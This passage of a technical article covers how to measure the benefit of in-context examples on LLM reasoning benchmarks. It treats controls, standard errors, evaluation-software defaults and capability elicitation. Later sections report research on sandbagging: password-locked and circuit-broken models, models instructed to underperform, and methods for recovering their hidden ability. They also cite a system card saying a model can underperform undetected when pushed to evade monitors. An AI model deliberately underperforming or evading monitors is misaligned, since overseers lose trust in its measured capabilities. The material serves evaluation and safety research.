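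A controlled comparison should repeat the whole curve with several nested sets of examples in different orders. Dwivedi and Soni cite earlier work in which reordering the examples changed accuracy by up to 30% in some models. To handle this, they always sorted their examples by category, which makes a run repeatable but ties the result to one order. With eight examples, the last two always come from the same category.

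The labels should also be balanced, because a bias toward the majority label can otherwise look like learning. With two labels, the list can be built from pairs, each with one "true" and one "false" problem in random order. Both labels then appear equally often at every even k, and at odd k the label with the extra example varies at random from set to set. Strict alternation would also balance the labels, but a model might continue the pattern.

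### Keeping everything else the same

The instruction, stated answer format, request for a chain of thought, extraction rule and output limit should be identical at every k. Cheng and colleagues included the same request to reason step by step in every prompt, with or without examples. Otherwise, comparing worked examples with a bare question would also measure the effect of asking for reasoning.

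Using the same extraction rule for every condition can still be unfair, as it was on GSM8K when the rule took the last number in each output. Before the full test, the experimenter should read perhaps 50 outputs for each value of k to check that the program extracts the answer the model gave. The output limit should be high enough that few answers reach it, and any that do should be counted.

A controlled comparison should report the readable-answer rate next to every accuracy figure. Dwivedi and Soni recommend making this mandatory and also keeping a sample of raw outputs. Other researchers can then apply a different extraction rule to those outputs without rerunning the models.

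A controlled comparison calculates all of a model's gains from the same zero-shot accuracy, measured once or averaged over several runs. In *Reason Analogically*, the smallest Gemma model's implied baseline differed between rows of the same table, which made its gains unreliable.

### Small changes in layout

Details unrelated to logic can change a score, as *The Atomic Instruction Gap* found with the style of option labels. *Three Ways of Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Chat* (2023) describes redesigning a prompt so that one template worked with and without examples. The researchers also made the line breaks in the examples match those at the end of the prompt, and performance improved.

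A formatting mismatch between the examples and the test question matters more when comparing shot counts than in an ordinary test, because it affects only the few-shot prompts. If every example has a space after "Answer:" and the test question doesn't, the zero-shot prompt is still consistent because it contains no examples.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) lists prompt formatting and answer extraction among the sources of random variation in a model's score, along with randomness in the output. One remedy is to write two or three versions of the instruction and layout, run each with every number of examples, and average the results. If a gain appears with one layout but not another, it probably has little to do with reasoning.

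### Chat templates

A chat template is the fixed text that marks where each message in a conversation begins and ends. Each family of chat models is trained on conversations in its own template. Without it, a model receives text in a format that its chat training didn't cover, and it may behave more like a base model. A controlled comparison therefore uses each model's own template at every k, including zero.

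The examples can be earlier turns of the conversation or plain text inside one message. *CLEVA* (2023), an evaluation platform for Chinese-language models, compared the two arrangements and found that GPT-4 and ChatGPT weren't sensitive to the choice. Those models are now old, and others may behave differently.

A report should state whether it presented the worked examples in a single message or as separate conversation turns, because a model that handles long conversations badly might lose accuracy from the turns rather than the examples. Running both versions on a few hundred questions would show whether the choice matters. *TurnWise* (2026) reports a gap between models' single-turn and multi-turn abilities. Training on artificial conversations raised scores on its multi-turn test by up to 12.8 points, so multi-turn performance depends partly on training. The paper didn't test worked examples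 presented as turns.

### Three control prompts

A gain from examples can come from their format, their labels, their content or just the extra text. Three control prompts, each matching the real few-shot prompt in number of examples or in length, help separate these causes.

The first masks the content. The example about Ada would become:

> xxx xxx xxx xxx xxx. xxx xxx xxx xxx. xxx xxx xxx xxx. Statement: xxx xxx xxx. Answer: true

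Masking the words in the in-context examples leaves the layout and the form of the answer visible but removes anything the model could learn about deduction. Any gain over the zero-shot prompt is then mostly a format effect. It is better to mask each word separately, because replacing a whole question with a single "xxx", as Cheng and colleagues did in one of their tests, also shortens the prompt.

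The second control keeps the questions but gives them wrong labels. If accuracy is as high as with the correct labels, the model isn't learning from the match between questions and answers. Shuffling the labels among the examples preserves their balance, though some will be right by chance. Making every label wrong is a stronger test, but on a true-or-false task it consistently demonstrates the opposite rule, so a model that learns well from examples could fall below its zero-shot score. This control suits examples that give only the answer, because in a worked example the wrong label also contradicts the reasoning above it.

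The third control replaces the examples with irrelevant text, such as part of an encyclopedia article, that has the same number of tokens and doesn't contain the answer words. Accuracy below the zero-shot score suggests that the added length alone does harm.

These effects can't simply be added together, because the wrong-label prompts remove the link between question and label, and the masked prompts remove that link along with everything else.

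Running the zero-shot prompt twice and calculating the "gain" from the first run to the second is also a useful check. The true gain is zero, so a large measured gain indicates a fault in the procedure or more randomness than expected. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model.

### Choosing the models

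A controlled comparison uses models of different sizes from one family and one generation. Otherwise the larger model may also differ in its training data, chat training or age, and any of these can change the gain. The parameters of every model should be stored at the same precision, and if the family has an optional reasoning mode, its setting should be the same for every model. Three or more sizes are much better than two, because with only two you can't tell a steady trend from one odd model.

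Models of every size should also get the same examples. This is easy to get wrong when a program chooses examples for each question. One of the three search methods Liu and colleagues used in *Reason Analogically* favoured examples that made the test question more predictable to a model. If the examples were selected separately for each model size, the small and large models had different prompts.

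A short trial run can show whether the questions are too hard or too easy to measure the effect of adding examples. The full comparison should use easier questions if a model is guessing and harder ones if it already scores 98%.

### The standard error of a gain

Suppose a model answers 500 questions with and without examples. With examples, 12% of its answers change from wrong to right and 8% change from right to wrong, so the gain is 4 percentage points. The standard error estimates how much that gain would typically vary across different sets of 500 similar questions.

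Score each question +1 if the examples corrected the answer, −1 if they spoiled it and 0 if nothing changed. The average is 0.04, and the variance is

0.12 + 0.08 − 0.04² = 0.1984

The standard error is √(0.1984 / 500) = 0.020, or 2.0 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimated gain, so it runs from 0.1 to 7.9 points and only just excludes zero.

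*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired method for comparing two models, and here we use it to compare two prompts. It is more precise than treating the two scores as unrelated. If accuracy rose from 60% to 64% on two separate sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the gain would be 3.1 points.

The standard error of the gain depends on how many answers the examples change. If the examples corrected 4% of the answers and spoiled none, the gain would still be 4 points, but its standard error would be only 0.9. A report should therefore give both the percentage of answers corrected and the percentage spoiled.

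Cheng and colleagues reported no standard deviations, on the grounds that their models always chose the most probable next token and so gave the same output every time. Their scores were repeatable but not necessarily precise, because another set of questions or another eight examples would have changed them.

### The standard error of the size interaction

The size interaction is a difference between two differences, so it is noisier than either gain. If two models' answers change at the rates above and the changes are independent, the standard error is

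√(2.0² + 2.0²) ≈ 2.8 points

With 500 questions, an interaction of 4 points would be only 1.4 standard errors from zero, which could easily be chance.

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, Miller's formula for the number of questions becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1984 + 0.1984) / 0.04² ≈ 1,950

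Halving the interaction to 2 points would quadruple the number of questions.

Few of the published comparisons are this large. With the 300 questions that *Reason Analogically* seems to have used for Logical Deduction, the same rates of change would give a standard error of 3.6 points. Gemma-3-27B gained 8.2 points more than Gemma-3-4B from two matching examples, which would be a little over two standard errors. That is reasonable evidence that the gains differ, but it leaves the size of the difference quite uncertain. Dwivedi and Soni had 200 articles and estimate that they would have needed at least 700 to detect the modest gains of their two strongest proprietary models.

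The two models' changes may not be independent. If the same examples tend to correct the same questions for both models, the interaction is easier to measure. A correlation of 0.3 between the changes would lower the standard error from 2.8 to 2.4 points and the number of questions needed from about 1,950 to 1,360. A negative correlation would raise both. Once the data are in, the experimenter can subtract the small model's change from the large model's on each question and calculate the variance of the differences, without assuming a correlation.

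Some questions are related. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh used four versions of each syllogism, and a model that gets one version right will probably get the others right too. Treating related questions as independent makes the standard error too small. In Miller's tests, the corrected standard error was 1.9 times as large as the uncorrected one on a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, and three times as large on a reading test with many questions per passage. The correction calculates the variance between groups of related questions, and resampling whole groups gives a similar result.

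### Repeated answers and temperature

Some of the noise arises because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance of a model's score by a third, and four cut it by half. Adding more answers can't cut the variance by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

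Wang measured these two kinds of noise on many model pairs and found that, in paired comparisons, the randomness of the answers usually contributed more than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, combining pairing with averaging reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Averaging is therefore a good option when a logic benchmark is small and writing more questions isn't practical.

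Lowering the temperature to make the answers less random is a poor substitute. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model gets every question with a chance above one half right and the rest wrong. This removes the randomness but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Changing the temperature can also change the average score, so every run should use the temperature at which people will use the model.

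### Adding the choice of examples

The calculations so far treat the examples as fixed. If the question is what four examples do in general, and not what these four do, the choice of examples is another source of error. With R sets of examples, the variance of the interaction is approximately

variance = 0.3968 / n + s² / R

Here s is the standard deviation of the interaction across example sets, as a fraction. The table shows the standard error in percentage points for s = 0.03 (3 percentage points).

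| Test questions | 1 example set | 5 sets | 20 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 2,000 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Five example sets with 500 questions give a slightly smaller error than one set with 2,000 questions and need fewer model calls. With a single set, the standard error cannot fall below 3 points, however many questions there are. With ten sets, detecting a 4-point interaction with 80% power would take about 3,500 questions. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic because averaging over ten sets also removes some of the noise in individual answers.

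To estimate s, we can calculate the interaction separately for each example set and take the standard deviation. The estimate will be a little too high because it includes some noise from individual answers, and it will be rough with only five sets. It is still better than leaving out the term, which implicitly sets s to zero.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same problem where one AI model grades the output of others. Ordinary error estimates did not include variation from the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. As the amount of data grew, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so less and less often, because more data narrowed them without reducing the error they left out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing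 as finding that typical standard errors are 40 to 60% too small.

Each average in the LogiNumSynth results covers 2,000 problems, which is about enough to detect a 4-point interaction, but each setting used one set of examples.

### Several models and small tests

Comparing every pair of models makes false positives more likely. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4%.

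In real data on six models with about 7 billion parameters, the correction also reduced the number of significantly different pairs from 5 of 15 to 3.

Mandujano Reyes recommends starting with a single test of whether the chat models differ at all, using a statistical model with a term for each question. To test whether the gain from examples grows with model size, the statistical model would also need terms for the number of examples and for its interaction with model size. It is simpler to choose one test in advance, such as whether the gain rises with the logarithm of the parameter count.

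A logistic model, which works in log-odds, often suits right-or-wrong scores. The interaction between the number of examples and model size can change sign between log-odds and percentage points, so the report should state which scale the test uses.

All these intervals assume that an average over many questions follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this assumption fails with fewer than a few hundred questions, so it isn't safe for a benchmark like AIME 2025, which has 30 problems.

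A statistically nonsignificant result doesn't show that examples make no difference. An experimenter can support that conclusion by deciding beforehand how small a difference is too small to matter, say 2 points, and then checking that the whole confidence interval lies between −2 and +2. The interval above, 0.1 to 7.9 points, excludes a loss but is consistent with both a negligible gain and a large one.

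### What evaluation software does by default

Most researchers run these tests with existing software, and its defaults can undo some of the precautions above. For example, lm-evaluation-harness, one of the most widely used programs, from the research group EleutherAI, doesn't apply a chat template by default (*Entry Points*). It prints a warning if the model's name or settings include "inst" or "chat", but the names of some chat models, such as Qwen3-8B, include neither.

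lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates* explains that when the user turns on the chat template, the program presents the examples as earlier messages and replies. A separate setting keeps the template but puts all the examples in one message. Its default differs between the two main functions that run an evaluation, so two researchers who both leave it unchanged may be using different prompts. Applying the template also removes the space that the program normally inserts before each answer.

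By default, lm-evaluation-harness picks examples at random, so the 3-shot set may not include the example in the 1-shot set. Its *Task Configuration Reference* lists an alternative called "first_n", which takes the first n examples from a file. This makes each smaller set part of the larger ones, and the experimenter can get new sets by shuffling the file. According to the *CLI Reference*, the random option uses the seed 1234 unless the user changes it, so repeating a run with the default seed doesn't measure the effect of choosing different examples.

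Other settings need checking too:

- lm-evaluation-harness' *Your First Task* draws its examples from the training data. If a benchmark has no test set, the program tests on the validation set, so examples taken from there could also be test questions.
- A comment in the program's code says that a benchmark whose own settings fix the number of examples at zero should keep zero, whatever the user requests. A "4-shot" run could then have no examples in it.
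- The user can choose text at which the output stops. If that text is a blank line, a long zero-shot answer with several paragraphs might end before its verdict, while a short answer copied from the examples' format would survive.
- Scoring by the probability of each option doesn't work through the chat interfaces that many commercial models use. A comparison that scores small open models by probability and a large closed one by its written answer has changed the scoring method along with the size.

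The program AISBench has an option that adds no examples, but according to its documentation, the test isn't zero-shot if the prompt template already contains some. Another program, flexeval from SB Intuitions, can balance the labels among the examples and has a setting meant to keep the test question out of them. But when the examples don't divide evenly among the labels, it gives the extra ones to the labels at the top of its list. With two labels, a 1-shot or 3-shot prompt therefore always has one more example of the first label than of the second.

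Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, builds a prompt in separate steps, which can include putting the question into a template and adding a system message (a general instruction at the start of the conversation). The template and the system message should be the same at every k.

*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that corrects for related questions and multiple comparisons and estimates how many questions a test needs. Its sample-size function is for the difference between two models, so testing whether the gain from more examples grows with model size needs a separate calculation.

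The simplest way to guard against all these problems is to read the prompts. lm-evaluation-harness can save every input and output, and reading one complete prompt for each model and each k will catch most mistakes.

### A model results table

The table below is a template with invented numbers for two models from one family on 2,000 questions, with five sets of four examples. Accuracy is in percent, with the readable-answer rate in brackets. Gains and interactions are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

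| Prompt | Small model | Large model | Small model's gain | Large model's gain | Size interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 58.0 (96.0) | 70.0 (99.0) | – | – | – |
| Irrelevant text | 57.0 (95.5) | 69.5 (98.9) | −1.0 (0.7) | −0.5 (0.7) | +0.5 (1.0) |
| 4 masked examples | 60.0 (99.2) | 70.5 (99.6) | +2.0 (1.1) | +0.5 (1.0) | −1.5 (1.4) |
| 4 examples, wrong labels | 60.5 (99.1) | 74.0 (99.5) | +2.5 (1.3) | +4.0 (1.3) | +1.5 (1.7) |
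| 4 correct examples | 62.0 (99.3) | 78.0 (99.6) | +4.0 (1.3) | +8.0 (1.3) | +4.0 (1.8) |

Below the table, the write-up should give the percentage of answers that the examples changed from wrong to right and the percentage they changed from right to wrong. Here, these are 12% and 8% for the small model and 13% and 5% for the large one. The write-up should also list the exact model versions, chat template, arrangement of the examples, output limit, temperature, random seeds and software version.

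In this invented case, the large model gains 4 points more than the small one from correct examples, with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 7.5. Masked examples provide half of the small model's gain and almost none of the large model's. The content of the examples therefore adds about 2 points for the small model and 7.5 for the large one. That gap of about 5.5 points is wider than the 4-point difference in total gain.

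## What the results show about eliciting a model's ability

A well-run comparison can show that examples raise a model's accuracy without showing whether they bring out an ability the model already had. This distinction matters when using a test score to judge what a model can do.

### From a gain to an ability

The argument that a gain reveals an existing ability has four steps:

1. With examples in the prompt, the model gets more of the same questions right, by more than chance would explain.
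2. The examples contain neither the answers to the test questions nor any rule or fact needed to work them out.
3. Examples don't change the model's parameters, so the extra correct answers must come from something the model could already do.
4. The zero-shot score therefore understated the model's ability.

Qwen2.5-14B's results on the hardest ProverQA deduction problems fit this argument fairly well. Its accuracy rose 18 points with eight examples, and every problem stated its own premises. Unless most of that gain came from format, the model could solve many problems it got wrong when asked directly.

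Step 2 is the hardest to check, because a worked example always contains some information. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives two informal definitions that help separate eliciting a capability from supplying it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt makes it do so, and a prompt is reasonable only if it doesn't effectively supply the capability. In a test of translating French words, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French-English dictionary.

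GPT-5's 67-point gain on *MatheMagic* with the rule unstated shows that it can learn a new rule from a prompt, which is a different ability from already knowing the rule. By this definition, the gain doesn't mean that GPT-5 already knew the altered arithmetic, because the examples supplied the information it needed to work out the rule.

A worked proof by contradiction is a borderline case because it adds no facts about the test question but may demonstrate a method the model wouldn't otherwise have used. One way to test whether it taught the method is to replace the proof with a hint such as "try assuming the opposite". If the hint raises accuracy just as much, the model could already use the method.

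If the examples only made the answers easier to read, the gain came from correcting a scoring problem and is not evidence about reasoning. The argument fails at step 1 if the gain is within the margin of error.

### What a zero gain leaves open

A model may be able to solve more problems than its score suggests, even when adding examples doesn't raise that score. In Cheng and colleagues' GSM8K results, Llama-3.1-8B scored 86% both with no examples and with eight, but only half of its errors were on the same problems. It solved 93% of the problems with at least one of the two prompts. That figure somewhat overstates the model's ability, since a second attempt gives any model another chance to get a problem right by luck.

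A different prompt may also help where the first one didn't. When Honda and colleagues kept the number of examples at eight but chose them separately for each question by embedding similarity, GPT-4.1's average on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks rose from 87.1% to 89.1%.

The same caution applies when a few-shot prompt seems to expose a limit. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested whether models with 7 to 9 billion parameters recognize what kind of capability a user's request calls for, using both a classifier trained on the models' internal activity and a fixed four-shot prompt that asked the models directly. The researchers warn that the gap between the two results applies only to that prompt and the program used to read the answers. Another prompt, or further training, might get the models to state what the classifier could detect.

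It is therefore very hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, as Greenblatt and colleagues point out, because there might always be a better prompt that nobody has found.

### Models that withhold an ability

Nobody knows how much of an ordinary model's ability a prompt has failed to bring out. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to hide an ability they know it has.

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues made password-locked models by training a capable model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, mainly by fine-tuning (further training) on solved problems.

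On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single solved problem often recovered most of the hidden performance. One solution can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. Training on one category of mathematics problem also restored performance on the others.

Eliciting a model's ability on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, took a few hundred solved problems. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a written solution carries more information than a single-letter answer and is harder to memorize.

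They report only that few-shot prompting was "sometimes not enough" on MMLU, without a figure for how much it recovered. The test was also severe, because the MMLU prompts used to lock the model already contained one correctly answered example, so the model had been trained to answer badly despite it.

More recent figures come from Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They used four versions of a Mistral model that Hofstätter and colleagues had built for *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Two were password-locked, and the other two had also gone through circuit breaking, which is meant to make the ability harder to recover by training the model's internal activity, not just its output, to differ when the password is missing.

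The table shows percentage accuracy without the password. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training a small set of added parameters. The fine-tuning figures are averages of five runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model | 5 examples in the prompt | LoRA fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.8 | 39.2 (11.9) | 28.2 (17.1) |
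| Password-locked, chat | 51.4 | 21.5 (11.0) | 17.8 (4.2) |
| Circuit-broken, base | 26.8 | 55.2 (5.2) | 58.4 (2.3) |
| Circuit-broken, chat | 28.1 | 34.0 (10.6) | 29.4 (10.7) |

In-context examples did much better than fine-tuning on both password-locked models and much worse on the circuit-broken base model. On the circuit-broken chat model, the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Niyigaba and colleagues don't give the models' scores with the password, so we can't calculate what share of the hidden ability each method recovered.

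The poor fine-tuning results seem to conflict with Greenblatt and colleagues' findings, but Niyigaba and colleagues apparently used only four solved problems, far fewer than the few hundred that the earlier password-locked model needed on MMLU.

Niyigaba and colleagues also tried starting the model's reply with a short phrase that committed it to giving the correct answer. With this phrase, the circuit-broken base model scored 60.8%, more than twice its accuracy with five examples. A tester who relied on few-shot prompting alone would have badly underestimated that model's ability.

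### Models told to underperform

A simpler way to hide an ability is to tell the model to give wrong answers. Niyigaba and colleagues did this with four other models, then either added five examples to the prompt or fine-tuned each model on four examples. The table shows the models' accuracy on MMLU.

| Model | Told to underperform | With 5 examples | With LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3 | 51.3 | 60.1 |
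| Mistral-24B | 24.3 | 15.6 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 73.0 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5 | 20.0 | 74.5 |

Five examples raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by almost 46 points but Llama-3.3-70B's by only 3.5, so the larger model didn't benefit more from examples here. Llama scored only 20% with examples, but fine-tuning on four solved problems raised its accuracy to 74.5%, which suggests that the lower score understated what it knew.

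Mistral-24B did worse with examples than without. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of 15.6% suggests that the model could often identify the right answer and was avoiding it, although unreadable answers could also lower the score.

Full fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B on four problems was unreliable, with an average accuracy of 63.6% and a standard deviation of 19 points. With 16 problems, the average rose to 73.8% and the standard deviation fell to 2 points, which was about as good as putting five examples in the prompt.

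Niyigaba and colleagues recovered more ability by also switching off a small share of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They chose the heads whose connections had weakened most when the model was underperforming. With the same five examples, this raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 20.0% to 47.1%.

These tests mostly measured knowledge rather than deduction, and the models were hiding answers on purpose. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that their results are less informative about ordinary failures, where a good answer may be further from what the model would naturally produce. Deliberate underperformance is also a concern outside the laboratory. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT 6 Astra* states that when testers push the model to evade its monitors, it can underperform in evaluations without being detected.

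### When the baseline is too weak

A new method can look impressive because the zero-shot baseline is far below what the model can do. *LogicDiff*, a clear example, was tested on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model that starts with a row of blanks and fills some in at each step, in any order. By default, the model first fills in the tokens it predicts with the highest probability, which leaves words such as "therefore" until late.

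*LogicDiff* (Aman, 2026) adds a small classifier that predicts what role each blank will play in the reasoning. The program fills in premises first, then connecting words, derived values and finally the conclusion. The language model's parameters stay the same. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Examples | Output limit | Default order | LogicDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 tokens | 22.0% | 60.7% |
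| 8 | 512 tokens | 70.0% | 70.0% |

LogicDiff improved accuracy by 38.7 points with no examples, but the improvement vanished with eight worked examples. Aman also retried, with eight examples, 30 problems that the default method had got wrong with none. The default method solved 29 of them and LogicDiff solved 27.

Aman concludes that worked examples and LogicDiff fix the same problem, because examples also show the model the order in which to reason. This is plausible, but the output limit doubled when the examples were added, so some of the default method's 48-point rise in accuracy could have come from having room to finish its answers. Aman acknowledges that the short limit is a weakness but doesn't report a run with a 512-token limit and no examples, which would separate the two effects.

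Much of LogicDiff's 38.7-point gain came from a baseline whose prompt and output limit badly understated the model's ability. The method would have seemed far less useful if it had first been compared with an ordinary few-shot prompt. A new elicitation method needs to beat the best simple prompt, not just the zero-shot one.

### The same number of examples, or the best number?

The number of in-context examples can also change which of two models scores higher, so a comparison that uses only one number can favour one of them. On the hardest ProverQA problems, Qwen3.5-9B led Llama-3.1-70B by 15 points with no examples, but Llama led by 3.5 points with eight.

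An alternative is to try several values of k and report each model's best score. This is fairer in one way, but it inflates the scores, because the highest of several noisy measurements is usually high partly by luck.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% with any number of examples from zero to five, and each of the six measured scores has an independent error, with a standard error of 2 points. The highest of six independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.27 standard errors above the mean, so the best score will average about 72.5%. The examples will appear to add 2.5 points even though they have no effect. The table shows the average inflation in points for other cases.

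| Shot counts tried | Standard error 1 | Standard error 2 | Standard error 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.6 |

In practice the errors aren't independent, because the model answers the same questions at every k. An unusually easy set of questions raises all six scores together, so it doesn't widen the gaps between them. If every pair of scores has a correlation of r, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it, to about 1.3 points.

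The inflation doesn't necessarily cancel out when we compare two models. If one model's scores have a standard error of 1 point and the other's have 3, perhaps because the second is more sensitive to which examples it sees, then picking the best of six inflates the second model's score by 2.5 points more than the first's.

Choosing k on one set of questions and measuring accuracy on another keeps luck in the first set from inflating the final score. With 2,000 questions, an experimenter could use 500 to find each model's best k and then measure accuracy at that k on the other 1,500. The score may be slightly below the model's true best, since 500 questions won't always identify the right k. The experimenter should try the same values of k, including zero, for every model.

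### What evaluators do

The UK AI Security Institute has used this approach in its question-and-answer tests. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes three separate sets of questions. The researchers take the examples for few-shot prompts from a training set, choose the best techniques on a validation set, and calculate the final score on a test set. They typically collect five answers to each question and average the grades.

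Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found that some models respond particularly well to few-shot prompting while others are more sensitive to settings such as temperature, so they tune the prompts separately for each model. This is a good reason not to use the same number of examples for every model when the aim is to find out what each one can do.

The AI Security Institute's more recent *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* puts less emphasis on examples. Its list of techniques includes access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticize each other, but not worked examples. However, the protocol also calls for exhausting any prompting technique that could improve performance, which would cover worked examples.

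Guidelines from METR (2024), a group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, likewise separate the tasks used to improve a model's performance from those used for the final score. They recommend using the best-performing version of the model and its supporting software. A final score well below the score on the first set of tasks may be a sign of overfitting.

METR also distinguishes real failures from "spurious" ones, which are easy to fix and have little to do with ability. Failing to follow a simple format is spurious, so the tester should fix the problem and rerun the task, or even count the attempt as a success. Getting a difficult piece of logic wrong is a real failure and should count as one. On a logic benchmark, this would mean fixing unreadable answers before drawing conclusions about reasoning. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses that it hasn't tested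 experimentally.

OpenAI makes a similar adjustment for refusals. GPT-6 Astra refuses some requests that could be misused, so its scores can understate its ability. OpenAI counts those refusals as successes to get an upper bound, according to the model's system card (the document that describes its safety testing), as quoted in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*.

Public comparisons of chat models often use no examples. A June 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies clear instructions "without examples or demonstrations". The research group Epoch AI also tests chat models zero-shot, with a chain of thought and each model's default temperature. Its benchmarks include GPQA Diamond and several sets of mathematics problems.

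Zero-shot testing avoids the problems of choosing examples and is close to how most people use chat models. But it also fixes the number of examples, at zero, which puts models that benefit from examples, such as Llama-3.1-70B on ProverQA, at a disadvantage. This may matter little for the strongest reasoning models, since examples barely changed the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 or GPT5-mini on LogiNumSynth.
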